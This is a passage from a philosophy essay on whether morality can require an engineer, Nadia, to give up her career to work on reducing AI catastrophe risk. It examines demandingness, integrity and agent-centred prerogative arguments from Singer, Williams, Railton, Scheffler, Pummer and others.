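Singer attributes a subtler version of the complaint to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, who worry that people will stop complying with a moral code that is too far beyond them. He replies that what people find possible depends partly on what others expect of them. Where people admire a rich man for giving away 5% of his income, a proposal to give half seems absurd, but it might not in a society that expected more. In any case, he says, the worry concerns only what we should demand of others. It may give 80,000 Hours a reason not to tell readers they have a duty to switch, but it doesn't bear on what Nadia herself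 ought to do.

### Kagan's challenge to those who want a limit

Many people want to say that you must rescue the child from the pond but need not give up your career. Shelly Kagan challenged this middle position in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). He argued that if you must rescue the child because the child's life matters and you can save it, you still have that reason when the rescue requires a large sacrifice. A defender therefore has to explain how the sacrifice can make it permissible to let the worse outcome happen.

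Most people accept that morality can require great sacrifices, so the size of the sacrifice does not by itself show that switching careers is optional. Suppose you are driving to hospital and will die unless you arrive soon, but the only way to get there in time is to run over a pedestrian. It would be wrong to do it, even though you will die if you don't.

The best answer is that a person can usually obey every prohibition on harming others and still spend nearly all her time as she likes. A duty to prevent as much harm as possible could take up all of that time, because our world contains so much preventable harm. One can therefore consistently hold that personal sacrifice limits our duties to help but not our duties to avoid harming. Kagan would ask why this difference should matter so much, since the victims die either way, and he argues in the book against attempts to justify the distinction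 between doing harm and allowing it. The answer shows that the middle position is coherent, but to show that it is true, its defenders also need a theory of why people may favour their own lives.

### The costs to people left unhelped

Sobel illustrates his doubts about the demandingness objection with a woman who will die unless a man with two healthy kidneys gives her one. Requiring the donation is hard on the man, but letting him refuse is harder on the woman, who dies. Yet nobody calls a morality that lets him refuse too demanding. Similarly, a morality that allows Nadia to stay saves her a quarter of a life while other people lose 80 lives in expectation.

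One reply is that only the man faces a demand. Although a permissive morality doesn't require anyone else to save the woman, it doesn't require her to die or imply that she has done anything wrong. That is a reasonable account of what "demand" means, but it doesn't answer Sobel's question of why the losses morality requires should count for more than the losses it allows. Consequentialists deny that they do, so the demandingness objection won't persuade them unless they first change their minds about that.

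This makes the objection a weak refutation of consequentialism, but it can still be useful to other people. Someone who already believes there is a deep moral difference between taking a woman's kidney and declining to give her one can consistently say that Nadia, too, may decline. But they cannot present the size of Nadia's sacrifice as a neutral reason to think so.

### Whether morality comes with a guarantee

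The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the demandingness objection with similar reasoning about other subjects. If you have been driving for hours and suspect that you took a wrong turn three hours ago, nobody would treat the long drive back as evidence that you took the right road. Similarly, if you will lose your legs without a very expensive treatment, the price is no evidence that losing them wouldn't be so bad. We accept that the facts and our own interests may require large sacrifices, and Carlsmith sees no obvious reason to expect morality to be different.

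He is surely right that the value of saving lives doesn't fall when saving them means giving up more. But defenders of the objection can agree, because they deny only that Nadia must save them, and whether someone must do something could well depend on how much they would have to give up. The treatment for your legs is equally valuable at any price, but it would be reasonable to refuse it if the price were high enough.

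Carlsmith also describes a conception of morality that would offer some guarantee against extreme demands. On this conception, moral obligations are like taxes that members of a community impose on one another for their common benefit and enforce through blame. People might never agree to a tax that took nearly everything, and too few would pay it. Similarly, a supposed duty that would take over most people's lives may not be a duty. The guarantee would have exceptions, since communities do ask for extreme sacrifices in wars and emergencies, and people who fear an AI catastrophe think we are in an emergency now.

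His comparison works best for someone who thinks of helping others as one of the things she cares about. If Nadia cared enough about the people at risk, she might decide that switching was worth it, just as an exhausting climb can be worth it for someone you love. She would then have no more reason than the driver to expect the answer to involve little sacrifice. But this concerns what she would want after reflection, and it doesn't follow that she would wrong anyone by staying.

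Carlsmith himself warns against making extreme sacrifices on the basis of whatever compelling argument is at hand. People burn out, and their reluctance may reflect something the argument has missed. Many movements have also told people to give up everything for a cause, and most of those movements were mistaken, so someone who hears such a demand from people worried about AI has good reason to check their numbers. An estimate of one person's influence on the fate of the world could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 320. But this is a doubt about the facts, and it would not excuse Nadia if the numbers held up.

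### Demands that never end

In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, Timmerman argues against Singer's principle by changing Singer's example. Singer's passer-by ruins some clothes once to save a drowning child. Timmerman imagines a woman, Lisa, who comes across a drowning child on her way to stop thieves from emptying her bank account. After she saves that child, there is another to save, and then another, possibly for the rest of her life. Timmerman thinks it is permissible for Lisa, at some point, to let a child drown for something that matters much less than a child's life. If so, the strong version of Singer's principle is false. He also thinks that people in rich countries are more like Lisa than like the passer-by, because there will always be another life they could save.

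As a defender of Singer can point out, the hundredth child has as much to lose as the first and is not to blame for arriving late. But Lisa has given up more by then. If we consider each pond separately, she must always wade in, because one more rescue is only a small sacrifice, whereas she will eventually have done enough if we add up her sacrifices over her life. Adding them up seems more reasonable, since she has only one life in which to make them all. Cholbi makes a related point about his biochemist, Gina. If she had to take the lobbying job, she would also have to accept every later offer of the same kind.

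Nadia would decide to switch only once, but she would live with the sacrifice every working day for perhaps 30 years. Switching would not be enough to satisfy Singer's strong principle, which would also require her to keep giving, including her evenings and much of her reduced salary, until giving more would harm her as much as it helped others. Timmerman's case is a good reason to reject a duty of that kind.

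It doesn't show that Nadia may refuse to switch in the first place. Lisa may stop after many rescues, but Nadia hasn't made one yet, and a limit on the total that morality can demand might be higher than a quarter of a life. She could try to reach the limit by donating a large part of her engineer's salary for decades instead. If that would do much less good than switching, she would still need to justify choosing it, and the obvious reason is that she could keep designing bridges.

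## The objection from personal projects and integrity

Bernard Williams tried to explain why an attachment like Nadia's to her bridges can matter in a way that utilitarian calculations leave out. He made his integrity objection in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), arguing that utilitarianism cuts people off from the projects and convictions their actions should come from. His best-known example is about whether to take a job, but that job is so unlike the one open to Nadia that only part of the objection applies to her.

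### George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He is offering to help partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

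A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he also objects to how utilitarians reach it. They find it obvious because they ask only which choice has better results, and it makes no difference to them that George himself would be doing the research.

In a second case, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot the other one. Here Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, so he isn't claiming that people's convictions always outweigh the consequences. But he thinks someone who finds Jim's decision easy has overlooked something.

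George's case also shows that the integrity objection differs from the demandingness objection. The job would bring George a salary and relieve his family, so the problem with telling him to take it can't be that it would leave him too badly off. Nadia, by contrast, has nothing against the new work but would lose a great deal by taking it. George is more like someone who joins an AI company to do a job more carefully than whoever would otherwise get it.

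### Responsibility for what one does oneself

Part of the objection is that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. Utilitarians have to deny this, because they are committed to what Williams calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we bring about. On this doctrine, if Jim refuses the offer, he is responsible for twenty deaths. Williams replies that the soldier who fires has intentions of his own, and that Jim's refusal doesn't make the soldier shoot. If the captain claimed that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying.

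This explains much of what is wrong with the advice to George. If he accepts, he makes weapons, and if he refuses, someone else does. But the distinction gives Nadia no reason to refuse work on AI risk, which is neither harmful nor contrary to her principles. At most it affects how we should judge her if she stays in her current job. If an AI company caused a catastrophe while she was designing bridges, it would be absurd to hold her as responsible as the people who built the system.

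She might still have had a duty to help prevent it. Someone who walks past the child in Singer's pond didn't push the child in, but most people think he acts wrongly. Williams says Jim could not adequately reply that the villagers were none of his business, and he calls it bad faith to suppose that our roles settle all our responsibilities. Nadia therefore can't just say that she is an engineer and that AI is somebody else's job. Williams also notes that utilitarianism seems to imply a boundless obligation to improve the world, and says we need some account of that obligation's limits. He puts this question aside because it has no direct bearing on cases like Jim's, but it is the question Nadia most needs him to answer.

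### Alienation from one's own convictions

Williams thinks that a utilitarian who counts George's distress as one of the job's bad effects misunderstands it, because the distress expresses George's belief that the work is wrong. To weigh it as he would weigh a headache, George would have to stop treating it as a sign of what he should do. He would then be detached from his own moral convictions, which is one thing Williams means by a loss of integrity.

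Williams adds that a strict utilitarian should probably give such feelings no weight. He imagines a majority so prejudiced that the presence of a harmless minority makes them miserable. If their misery counts, a utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority. A utilitarian can avoid this by ignoring distress that people feel only because of views that are mistaken by utilitarian standards. But then George's distress wouldn't count either, because by those standards he is wrong to object to the job.

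Nadia's sadness about leaving engineering is different. It comes from her love of the work, not from a belief that leaving would be wrong, so she can count it as a loss without betraying her beliefs. The assumed figure of a quarter of a life already includes that loss. This strand of the objection would instead apply to an engineer who thought that worrying about extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, because switching would mean spending her days promoting a view she rejected.

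### A project as what a life is about

The remaining strand fits Nadia better. Williams points out that people usually become happy by being absorbed in other things, such as a person, a cause, an institution or a career, rather than by pursuing happiness. He uses "project" broadly, for anything from wanting food to hating injustice, and calls the projects people identify with most deeply "commitments". These commitments are personal projects in the sense of aims that give a life meaning and partly make people who they are.

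A utilitarian has to regard her own commitments as one source of satisfaction among all those she could affect, and drop them if other people's actions change the calculation. Williams thinks it absurd to demand that someone "just step aside" from a project he has built his life around. It would turn him into a channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best decision. Utilitarians may answer that the calculation already includes the pain of giving the project up. Williams replies that a person willing to look at the project that way has already lost the argument.

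This applies even if the new job is harmless. If Nadia has built her life around bridges, the figure of a quarter of a life implies that her work can be traded for other goods, and she may never have thought of it that way. She also has to give up her work because of other people's choices. If AI companies stopped building dangerous systems, she could keep designing bridges with a clear conscience.

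Even so, her complaint is weaker than George's, because he would have to act against a commitment central to his life, while she would only have to stop pursuing one. Williams also accepts that Jim should probably shoot one person to save nineteen. If a commitment as serious as Jim's opposition to killing can give way to save nineteen lives, it would be odd if a commitment to bridges could never give way to save 80 lives.

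Nadia has two replies. First, Jim has to do one terrible thing and can then go home, while she would have to leave her work for good. Second, the nineteen villagers are standing in front of Jim and will certainly live if he shoots, whereas her new work would almost certainly save nobody. Williams says that it may matter whether the people at risk are actual and present, or "hypothetical, or future, or merely elsewhere", but he doesn't say how much.

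Nadia should also be careful how she states her reason for staying. According to Webber (2023), Williams later held that people display integrity when they act from the dispositions and motives that are most deeply their own, but that a further desire to act on one's deepest commitments just because they are one's own would be self-indulgent. So Nadia had better say that she is staying for the sake of the bridges, not to be true to herself. That reason is more attractive, but it raises the question of whether the bridges are worth more than what she could do elsewhere.

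### Giving up a project from within

People often leave projects for reasons of their own. Suppose Nadia starts reading about AI in the evenings, finds herself thinking about it at work, and after a year cares more about it than about bridges. If she then changes careers, her new work flows from what she now takes most seriously, so Williams's objection does not apply. He allows that a commitment may be what only one section of a person's life is about.

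*The Alienation Objection*, another page from the online introduction to utilitarianism, argues that a utilitarian can be motivated partly by direct concern for particular people. Nadia's parents and friends are among the people a catastrophe would kill, so she could switch careers for their sake rather than to increase total well-being.

Nadia's love of designing bridges might even give her a reason to stop. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has suggested that if humanity were going to die out within a generation, many activities would seem less worthwhile to us, and some might seem pointless. Engineers design bridges for people who will cross them decades later. If those people are a large part of why Nadia loves her work, she already has some reason to care whether they will exist. Another engineer, who mainly enjoys solving structural problems, might not have this reason.

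If Nadia comes to care more about AI risk, the integrity objection no longer applies to her, and she would probably lose much less than a quarter of a life. But if she has a duty to switch, she has it even if she understands the argument and remains unmoved. She might reasonably have a duty to look into the subject, perhaps by taking a short course, since she would give up little and could still decide either way. If she must also make herself care because the calculation favours it, then the calculation Williams objected to still determines how she lives, by first determining what she cares about.

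But morality doesn't usually exempt people from a duty just because they don't care about the people it protects. If Nadia may stay in her job, it has to be because her attachment to bridges deserves respect, not merely because she is indifferent to AI risk. She might also feel nothing for the new work but sincerely believe that it would be wrong to stay. Her moral beliefs are as much her own as her love of bridges is, so she would then be going against part of herself whichever job she chose.

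### Railton's consequentialist who does not always calculate

Railton (1984) replied to Williams on behalf of consequentialists in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He describes a husband, John, who says he takes such good care of his wife because people should help when they are well placed to, and he knows her needs best. She might well find this hurtful. Another husband, Juan, says he loves his wife Linda and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When a friend asks about needier people, and only then, Juan adds that the world is better for having relationships like theirs, though he doesn't think it acceptable just to retreat into his own little circle.

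Juan may be what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person wants to lead the life that does the most good, but doesn't try to work out the best action every time, because constant calculation often has worse results. He can act out of love, as long as he would seek a different sort of life if he came to think his own was morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who was so obsessed with winning that he played badly, and who wins more after deliberately learning to love the game for its own sake. The player's love of tennis is genuine, although he would have dropped the experiment if his play hadn't improved.

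On this account, Nadia could be a consequentialist and still become absorbed in her drawings without asking whether she should be doing something else. Railton also denies that a commitment has to be unconditional to be real, writing that "contingency is not expendability." When friends drift apart or people change their life plans, we don't conclude that they were never committed.

Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley disagree. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995), they argue that the problem goes beyond the consequentialist's motives, because the conditions that govern a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is. This is a serious objection about friendship. You might well feel less of a friend to someone who would drop you if the greater good required it, even if the thought never crossed their mind. The objection has less force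 against Nadia, because she is devoted to a bridge and not to a person who could object that her devotion is conditional.

The more important limit on Railton's reply is that a sophisticated consequentialist would still calculate before choosing a career, because career decisions are rare and slow and have large effects. One of his examples may seem to help Nadia. Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he pays for an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have gone to a charity that would dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says the trip is wrong if the well would do more good. But he adds that Juan should perhaps be the sort of person who makes the trip, because if he were less devoted to Linda, he might become cynical and do less good over his life.

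Nadia could similarly say that the devotion that keeps her in engineering may also make her careful at work and generous to other people. But it is hard to believe that this devotion does enough good elsewhere to make up for 80 lives. Even if it did, Railton would say that she has an admirable character but acts wrongly by staying.

Railton also gives reasons to be suspicious of the projects we already have. We often form them when young, under the influence of a particular family or class, and someone who never examines them loses some autonomy. He adds that Williams's way of thinking favours people who are comfortable with the status quo. Women's progress towards equality disrupted projects on which many men had built their lives, but that disruption was not a good argument against equality. Nadia's bridges oppress nobody, so the example doesn't count against her, but it shows that a project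 isn't protected just because it is central to someone's life.

He admits that he has said more about how morality disrupts people's lives than about how much it demands of them. He shows that Nadia could be a consequentialist and still love bridges. But she might have to give them up, and his reply does not make that loss smaller.

### Ashford on integrity in a world of emergencies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two ideas in ordinary talk about integrity, that it is a relation people have to themselves and that it is connected with acting morally. Williams stresses the first. Elizabeth Ashford accepts that integrity is valuable, and argues in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000) that once we ask what makes it worth having, we find that it commits us, as the world now is, to extremely demanding obligations to other people. She thinks this follows from any plausible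 account of our obligations, including Williams's own.

Suppose Nadia sincerely thinks of herself as someone who would give up a great deal to save a stranger's life. If she could save strangers by switching careers and doesn't, she compromises her integrity, because her life fails to match her convictions, however well it matches her love of engineering.

Almost everyone agrees that people should put their projects aside in an emergency. Ashford describes the present state of the world as "a constant emergency situation", because there are always people in serious danger whom better-off people could help. She concludes that we can't currently avoid a deep conflict between our moral obligations and our personal projects, and she considers it a strength of utilitarianism that it makes this conflict plain. She also thinks we could achieve a better state of the world in which the two would seldom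 seriously conflict.

A later article, *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, rejects the step from rescuing a particular person to a general duty to humanity, and denies that the analogy shows that morality is highly demanding. This step is harder to justify for AI than for poverty, because the people Ashford has in mind, like those in Care's argument, are already in danger, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Someone could accept everything Ashford says about famine and still doubt that the risk from AI is an emergency in the same sense.

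Her point about a better world does carry over to AI. Railton makes the same point about disaster relief. In a country without organised relief, people everywhere might have to stop what they were doing and help, but in a country with a good public system they should probably stay at home, because untrained volunteers would get in the way. Like Care's duty to put service first, a duty for Nadia to switch careers would therefore depend on how well others are managing the risk. This kind of dependence was part of what Williams found absurd, but it is less absurd than he suggests, since every duty to help depends on what others have done or failed to do.

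Ashford doesn't deny that Nadia would lose something of great value. If Ashford's argument holds for AI, Nadia should switch careers, even though she had a good reason to stay.

### Venkatesh's case against commitment

In *Against commitment*, Venkatesh (2022) takes Williams to be making a claim about how people see their options. If Nadia is committed to bridges in this sense, she isn't ordinarily willing to consider giving them up. She can imagine it, and might even do it under extreme pressure, but she would have to think in a new and unsettling way. Venkatesh agrees with Williams that a utilitarian can't have commitments of this kind, because any project might turn out to be one they should drop. But he argues that the fault lies with commitment, because several principles that appeal to people who reject utilitarianism also rule it out.

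Under one of them, which he calls Rescue, we ought to consider saving people in our immediate vicinity from serious and urgent dangers when we can. For example, we should at least consider missing an important job interview to save a drowning child. Venkatesh argues that people on the other side of the world now count as immediate in the relevant sense, because our lives are bound up with theirs through what we buy, make and throw away. He doesn't think this extends to people in the far future. Rescue could still apply to Nadia, since the 80 lives are an average over people alive today. But it applies only if an AI catastrophe is a serious and urgent danger, which many experts dispute.

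Another principle, Non-Instrumentalisation, is that if we use other people's abilities, activities or bodies in pursuing a project, we should sometimes be prepared to give it up for their sake. Otherwise we are treating them as tools. This fits Nadia's case well, because she can't build a bridge without the people who mine the ore, make the steel and pour the concrete, and all of them would die in the catastrophe.

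Venkatesh takes a further principle, Responsibility, from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: everyone whose actions contribute to unjust social structures is responsible for working to remedy the injustice. Young's main example is the clothing industry, in which shoppers, brands and factory owners all help to keep working conditions bad, though no single one of them is to blame for the whole. Someone who loves fashion and joins a campaign to change the industry has to accept that success might end fashion as she knows it. Nadia's position differs because her bridges contribute little if anything to the risk from AI.

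Venkatesh grants that regarding our projects as dispensable may be alienating. But he thinks that refusing to do so alienates us from other people, since we then shut them out of our thoughts whenever a commitment is at stake. He draws on Marx and Bakunin to argue that this also leads us to misunderstand our own projects, which depend on other people for their materials and much of their meaning.

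If he is right, being a bridge engineer doesn't entitle Nadia to refuse even to think about switching. That is much weaker than a duty to switch. Rescue requires her only to consider helping, and as Venkatesh points out, someone could in theory comply with it without ever saving anybody. He doesn't object to her caring deeply about bridges, provided she is willing to ask whether she should give them up. Being willing to give up a project for some reasons is also very different from being willing to give it up whenever that would increase the total good. Nadia might leave engineering to nurse her dying father, but not because she calculated that another job would do slightly more good.

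Venkatesh considers a revised objection along these lines, on which people may treat their commitments as dispensable, but not for utilitarian reasons. He answers that this is just a version of the general complaint that utilitarians are wrong about which moral reasons we have. He is probably right, but the general complaint is the one Nadia needs. She can admit that 80 lives are a reason to switch and still deny that her love of bridges counts only for as much as it adds to the total. Williams doesn't tell her how much more it counts for, since he says that his considerations don't by themselves settle practical dilemmas. Scheffler responded to the problems Williams raised by proposing an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint.

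## Permissions to favour one's own life

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) thinks that Williams's objection is too broad as it stands. If the complaint is that utilitarianism makes Nadia's freedom to design bridges depend on the state of the world, it applies to almost every moral theory except egoism, because nearly all of them require people to drop their projects when things get bad enough. Scheffler thinks the problem is instead that consequentialism requires people to put effort into their projects in strict proportion to the value of doing so from an impartial standpoint, and people don't naturally care about things in that way. Nadia did not come to love bridges by estimating what they are worth to the world, and she cares about them far more than such an estimate would justify.

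The agent-centred prerogative lets people give their own interests more weight, within limits, than those interests have from an impartial standpoint. It goes further than Singer's rule of thumb that people should mainly look after their own lives, because it would let Nadia stay in her current career even when staying does less good. It never forbids her to switch, and if she switches when she was permitted to stay, her act is supererogatory.

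Scheffler rejects the simple idea of setting the limits by requiring people to produce the best outcome half of the time and leaving them free for the other half. Each person would then alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the values and actions of the two could hardly belong to a single life. No moral restraint would apply during the egoist half, so a sadist could spend it hurting people.

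### The formula and Nadia's number

Scheffler instead lets people count their own interests for more than other people's, by some fixed multiple. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, found the original wording garbled and restated it with a multiplier, M, which Scheffler later used himself. To find out whether Nadia may stay, we would:

1. List every alternative that would be better than staying from an impartial standpoint.
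2. For each one, estimate how much other people would lose if she stayed instead of taking it, and how much she would lose by taking it.
3. Multiply her loss by M.
4. Compare the two. If other people's loss is the greater for any alternative on the list, she may not stay. Otherwise she may.

Counting only people alive today, Nadia's switch would save 80 lives in expectation and cost her a quarter of a life, so she may stay only if M is at least 320. (Scheffler usually writes about outcomes rather than chances, but he says this is a simplification and that most consequentialist theories use expected value.)

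The M she needs rises with her chance of averting the catastrophe and falls as her own loss grows:

| Chance that her work averts the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | M needed if she loses a quarter of a life | M needed if she loses a hundredth of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 320 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 32,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million | 80 million |

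Nadia has to pass the test against every alternative, including partial ones. Suppose M is 350, which is high enough to let her refuse a permanent switch. Suppose also that working on AI risk for four years and then going back to bridges would save eight lives in expectation, and that her own loss would be a fiftieth of a life. Her loss multiplied by 350 comes to seven lives, which is less than eight, so she may not simply stay. She would be permitted to return to bridges after the four years.

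The same calculation applies to donations. If Todd is right that Nadia could save 80 lives without changing jobs, and if donating would be a hundredth as bad for her as losing her life, she would be permitted to refuse only if M were at least 8,000. Under the prerogative, she might therefore be permitted to stay in her career but still be required to donate a good part of her salary.

### Scheffler's rationale

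Scheffler defends such a permission by appealing to what he calls the independence of the personal point of view, not just to our intuitions. Each of us plans and lives from a particular standpoint, from which our own projects matter to us regardless of how they rank in an impartial assessment. He thinks a moral theory for people should take account of this fact.

A consequentialist can treat the loss of a project as a serious hardship and try to ensure that as many people as possible succeed in their projects. Scheffler calls this the maximisation strategy. Nadia would still have to switch careers under it, because everyone who might die in the catastrophe has projects too. Scheffler contrasts it with a liberation strategy, which lets a person's projects help determine what she may do, beyond what they contribute to the total good.

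He claims only that liberation is one rational response, given a certain view of why the personal standpoint matters. He accepts that someone with different ultimate moral attitudes could reject it.

Kagan thinks that Scheffler fails to show even this much. The liberation strategy responds to the fact that people don't usually act from an impartial standpoint by permitting them not to. Kagan asks why that response is rational, since the fact that people will do something anyway doesn't make it permissible. He offers two possible repairs but isn't sure that either would work. A general duty to do the most good might not motivate people in the way a genuine duty must. Or commitments and close relationships might be valuable enough for morality to leave people some freedom to pursue them.

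None of this determines how large M is. Scheffler acknowledges that his rationale would fit equally well with an egoist's version of the permission, under which Nadia could always put herself first.

### What could fix M

Scheffler never gives M a value. He calls the appearance of mathematical precision artificial, but he thinks common-sense morality relies on rough weightings of this kind and that any acceptable alternative to consequentialism will probably need them. If so, we might work backwards from particular judgements to a rough weighting.

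Kagan says that most of us believe we need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. If losing $10,000 would be a thousandth as bad for a comfortable person as dying, M must be at least 1,000, and Nadia may stay. In Singer's pond case, if ruining his clothes is a millionth as bad for the rescuer as dying, M must be below one million, since otherwise he would be permitted to walk past the drowning child.

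Cases involving larger sacrifices suggest a lower value for M. Suppose you can save people from a collapsing building only by losing both arms, and losing them is as bad as losing a quarter of your life. Most people would let you refuse if only one person were trapped, which requires M to be at least four. But if M were 1,000, you could let 250 people die to keep your arms, and many who would excuse the first refusal would not excuse this one. Nadia's loss is equally large, so her case seems closer to this example than to a request for $10,000.

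One explanation for the mismatch is that requests for $10,000 would keep coming, like the drowning children in Timmerman's case of Lisa. If someone faced such a request only once, more of us would probably say that they must pay. The high M from small sacrifices may therefore come from adding up a lifetime of them, in which case we can infer little from it about a single large sacrifice. An M of 320 isn't absurd, but someone who thinks that you must give up your arms to save 80 people can't also use Scheffler's formula to excuse Nadia, unless the uncertainty of her rescue matters in itself.

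Scheffler also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, however much is at stake for others. If there is such a cap, M is irrelevant to sacrifices above it. But the cap would protect Nadia only if it were no higher than a quarter of a life, and a cap that low would also let someone refuse the same loss when it was certain to save everyone alive.

### Whether the permission would also allow killing

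The formula compares only the sizes of the losses, not how they come about. Kagan objects that it therefore permits people to harm others for their own benefit. If M is large enough to let you keep $10,000 rather than save a stranger's life, it seems also to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. The problem looks worse at the scale of Nadia's case. Suppose she could save her career only by building a bridge that would collapse and kill 80 people. If M is 320, the formula appears to allow her to build it.

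Scheffler replied in "Prerogatives without Restrictions", a 1992 essay he revised for a later edition of his book, that Kagan's two sums of $10,000 are not equal losses. Someone who pays to save a stranger gives up money they already have, whereas someone who decides not to kill their uncle gives up money that would have come with horror, shame, the risk of prison and probably a damaged life. Most people would lose little or nothing overall by not killing, so the formula forbids the killing.

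Scheffler answers that some of the penalties for killing, such as prison, apply even to a psychopath who could kill without a qualm. He also points out that a general practice of killing for gain would be far worse for everyone than a general practice of keeping one's money. But the formula applies to acts one at a time, and no single killing has the effects of a general practice. Scheffler sees this difficulty and suggests that the prerogative might need a rule against harming, justified by the effects of the rule as a whole.

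His more direct solution is to build the prohibition into the permission. On this "no-harm" version, people may give their own interests extra weight, but they may not harm others in pursuing ends that fall short of the best outcome. Scheffler proposed a similar version in his doctoral dissertation but dropped it because he thought any reason for it would equally support a ban on harming one person to prevent greater harm to others, and he finds such bans hard to justify. He later changed his mind, arguing that rules against harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than rules that tell people to prevent harm. This is a reason to forbid harming others out of self-interest, but not a reason to forbid harm that produces the best outcome overall.

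Scheffler doesn't regard the argument as conclusive, but Nadia needs only the no-harm version. It permits her to design safe bridges instead of working on AI, but forbids her to build the lethal one. It also removes one reason for keeping M low, because even a large M would no longer permit killing for the sake of a career. A person whose present job makes an AI catastrophe more likely could not so easily use this version to justify staying in that job.

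### Medicine, music and well-paid AI work

Scheffler's permission to stay applies only if switching would be a sacrifice. If a person would lose nothing overall by switching, M multiplies zero, and any benefit to others is enough to make staying wrong. Some work on AI is well paid. Suppose an AI company offers Nadia a safety post at several times her salary, and what she could do with the money would fully make up for giving up her work on bridges. Under the formula, staying would then be wrong, however large M is.

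Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, argues that people can be free to refuse even then. He first distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason tends to make an act a duty. If you can save a stranger from a falling boulder by pressing a button, without losing anything, you have a requiring reason to press it and no reason not to, so you must. A permitting reason only helps to make an act allowed. If you could save the stranger only by losing your arms, your requiring reason to help would be just as strong, but the loss would give you a permitting reason not to, so you may either help or refuse.

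Losing your arms would make your life worse, and Scheffler's prerogative covers losses of that kind. Pummer's interest is in "compensated altruism", in which helping others leaves you better off overall. He gives three examples:

- You can spend decades in medicine or in music. You would enjoy them equally, but medicine pays much better and would make your life better overall. As a doctor you would save many lives, and as a musician none.
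- You can continue in music or take two years to set up a company that delivers medicine to developing countries. You wouldn't enjoy the two years, but you would save many lives, make a lot of money and be able to return to music.
- You can save a stranger from a collapsing building by sacrificing your arms, and you would immediately receive robotic arms that are stronger and more dexterous.

In each example, Pummer thinks you are allowed to decline to help. He therefore rejects Joe Horton's principle that you ought to spare someone significant harm if you can do so without ending up worse off overall or breaking any moral constraint. Horton's principle resembles the duty that 80,000 Hours tentatively proposes.

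### Five explanations that fall short

Pummer considers five explanations of why you may decline to help even when you would be compensated, and argues that none of them covers all his examples. Uncertainty about whether the compensation will arrive doesn't explain why it still seems permissible to choose music when you are sure that medicine would be better for you. Psychological difficulty doesn't explain why you could still refuse to give up your arms, which would surely be hard, if you had accidentally swallowed a drug that made it easy.

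Helping may involve burdens that are bad in themselves, even when later benefits outweigh them, but Pummer thinks the permission would remain if these burdens were tiny and the choice still made a large difference to how your life unfolds. It would also remain if helping interfered with none of your personal projects. Merely preferring music can't be enough to give you the permission, because someone who would rather not press the button that stops the boulder still has to press it.

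Projects would explain the permission in Nadia's case, since she has built her life around bridges. Pummer accepts that projects can explain some cases. He wants an account that also covers a school leaver who likes the idea of engineering but has not yet built anything.

### Constant reasons to help

Pummer argues that we have strong requiring reasons to help strangers nearly all the time, including reasons to take up certain careers. If someone were drowning thousands of miles away and you could put a life buoy within their reach by pressing a button, it seems that you would have to press it, even if this meant a significant sacrifice and even if others could help but wouldn't. He therefore rejects the simpler view that we have no requiring reasons to help distant strangers, beyond perhaps a duty to do a limited amount.

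That seems to mean you would have to help nearly all the time, since an hour spent raising money could save a life and is a small sacrifice. Pummer replies that what you could or will sacrifice over your whole life can strengthen your permission to refuse a particular sacrifice now. Pummer also thinks you don't have to keep thinking about the people you could help, or apologise to each one you don't help.

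Pummer leaves open whether the sacrifices that count are those a person could make over a lifetime or only those he will make. Consider a miser who could give generously throughout his life but won't. He may refuse today's request as freely as a generous person may if the sacrifices he could make count, but his excuse is much weaker if only the sacrifices he will make do. In an earlier book, Pummer suggested that, for some purposes, the sacrifices you reasonably expect to make are the ones that count. On that view, Nadia's permission to turn down further demands would be stronger if she expected to give away a large part of her salary over the coming decades than if she expected to keep it all.

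But adding up sacrifices can't explain why you may choose music over medicine. Pummer thinks you may do so even in an imagined world where this choice is your only chance ever to help anyone.

### A permission to choose between different lives

His own explanation is that you have a permitting reason based on autonomy. According to his Feature Choice View, at least where nobody's rights are at stake, you have such a reason to choose between options if and only if they differ in their valuable features. A valuable feature is anything it makes sense to value, promote, honour or admire, such as creativity, wealth or health.

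The permission is stronger the more the options differ in these features, and the more you favour the features of the one you choose. Options can differ in kind or in amount. Careers in music and medicine differ greatly in both, since the work is very different and either career lasts for decades. An hour of violin practice and an hour of physiology differ just as much in kind but involve little time. Careers as a violinist and a violist also last for decades but differ little in kind. Favouring a feature can range from choosing an option partly because of it to making it a central project of your life.

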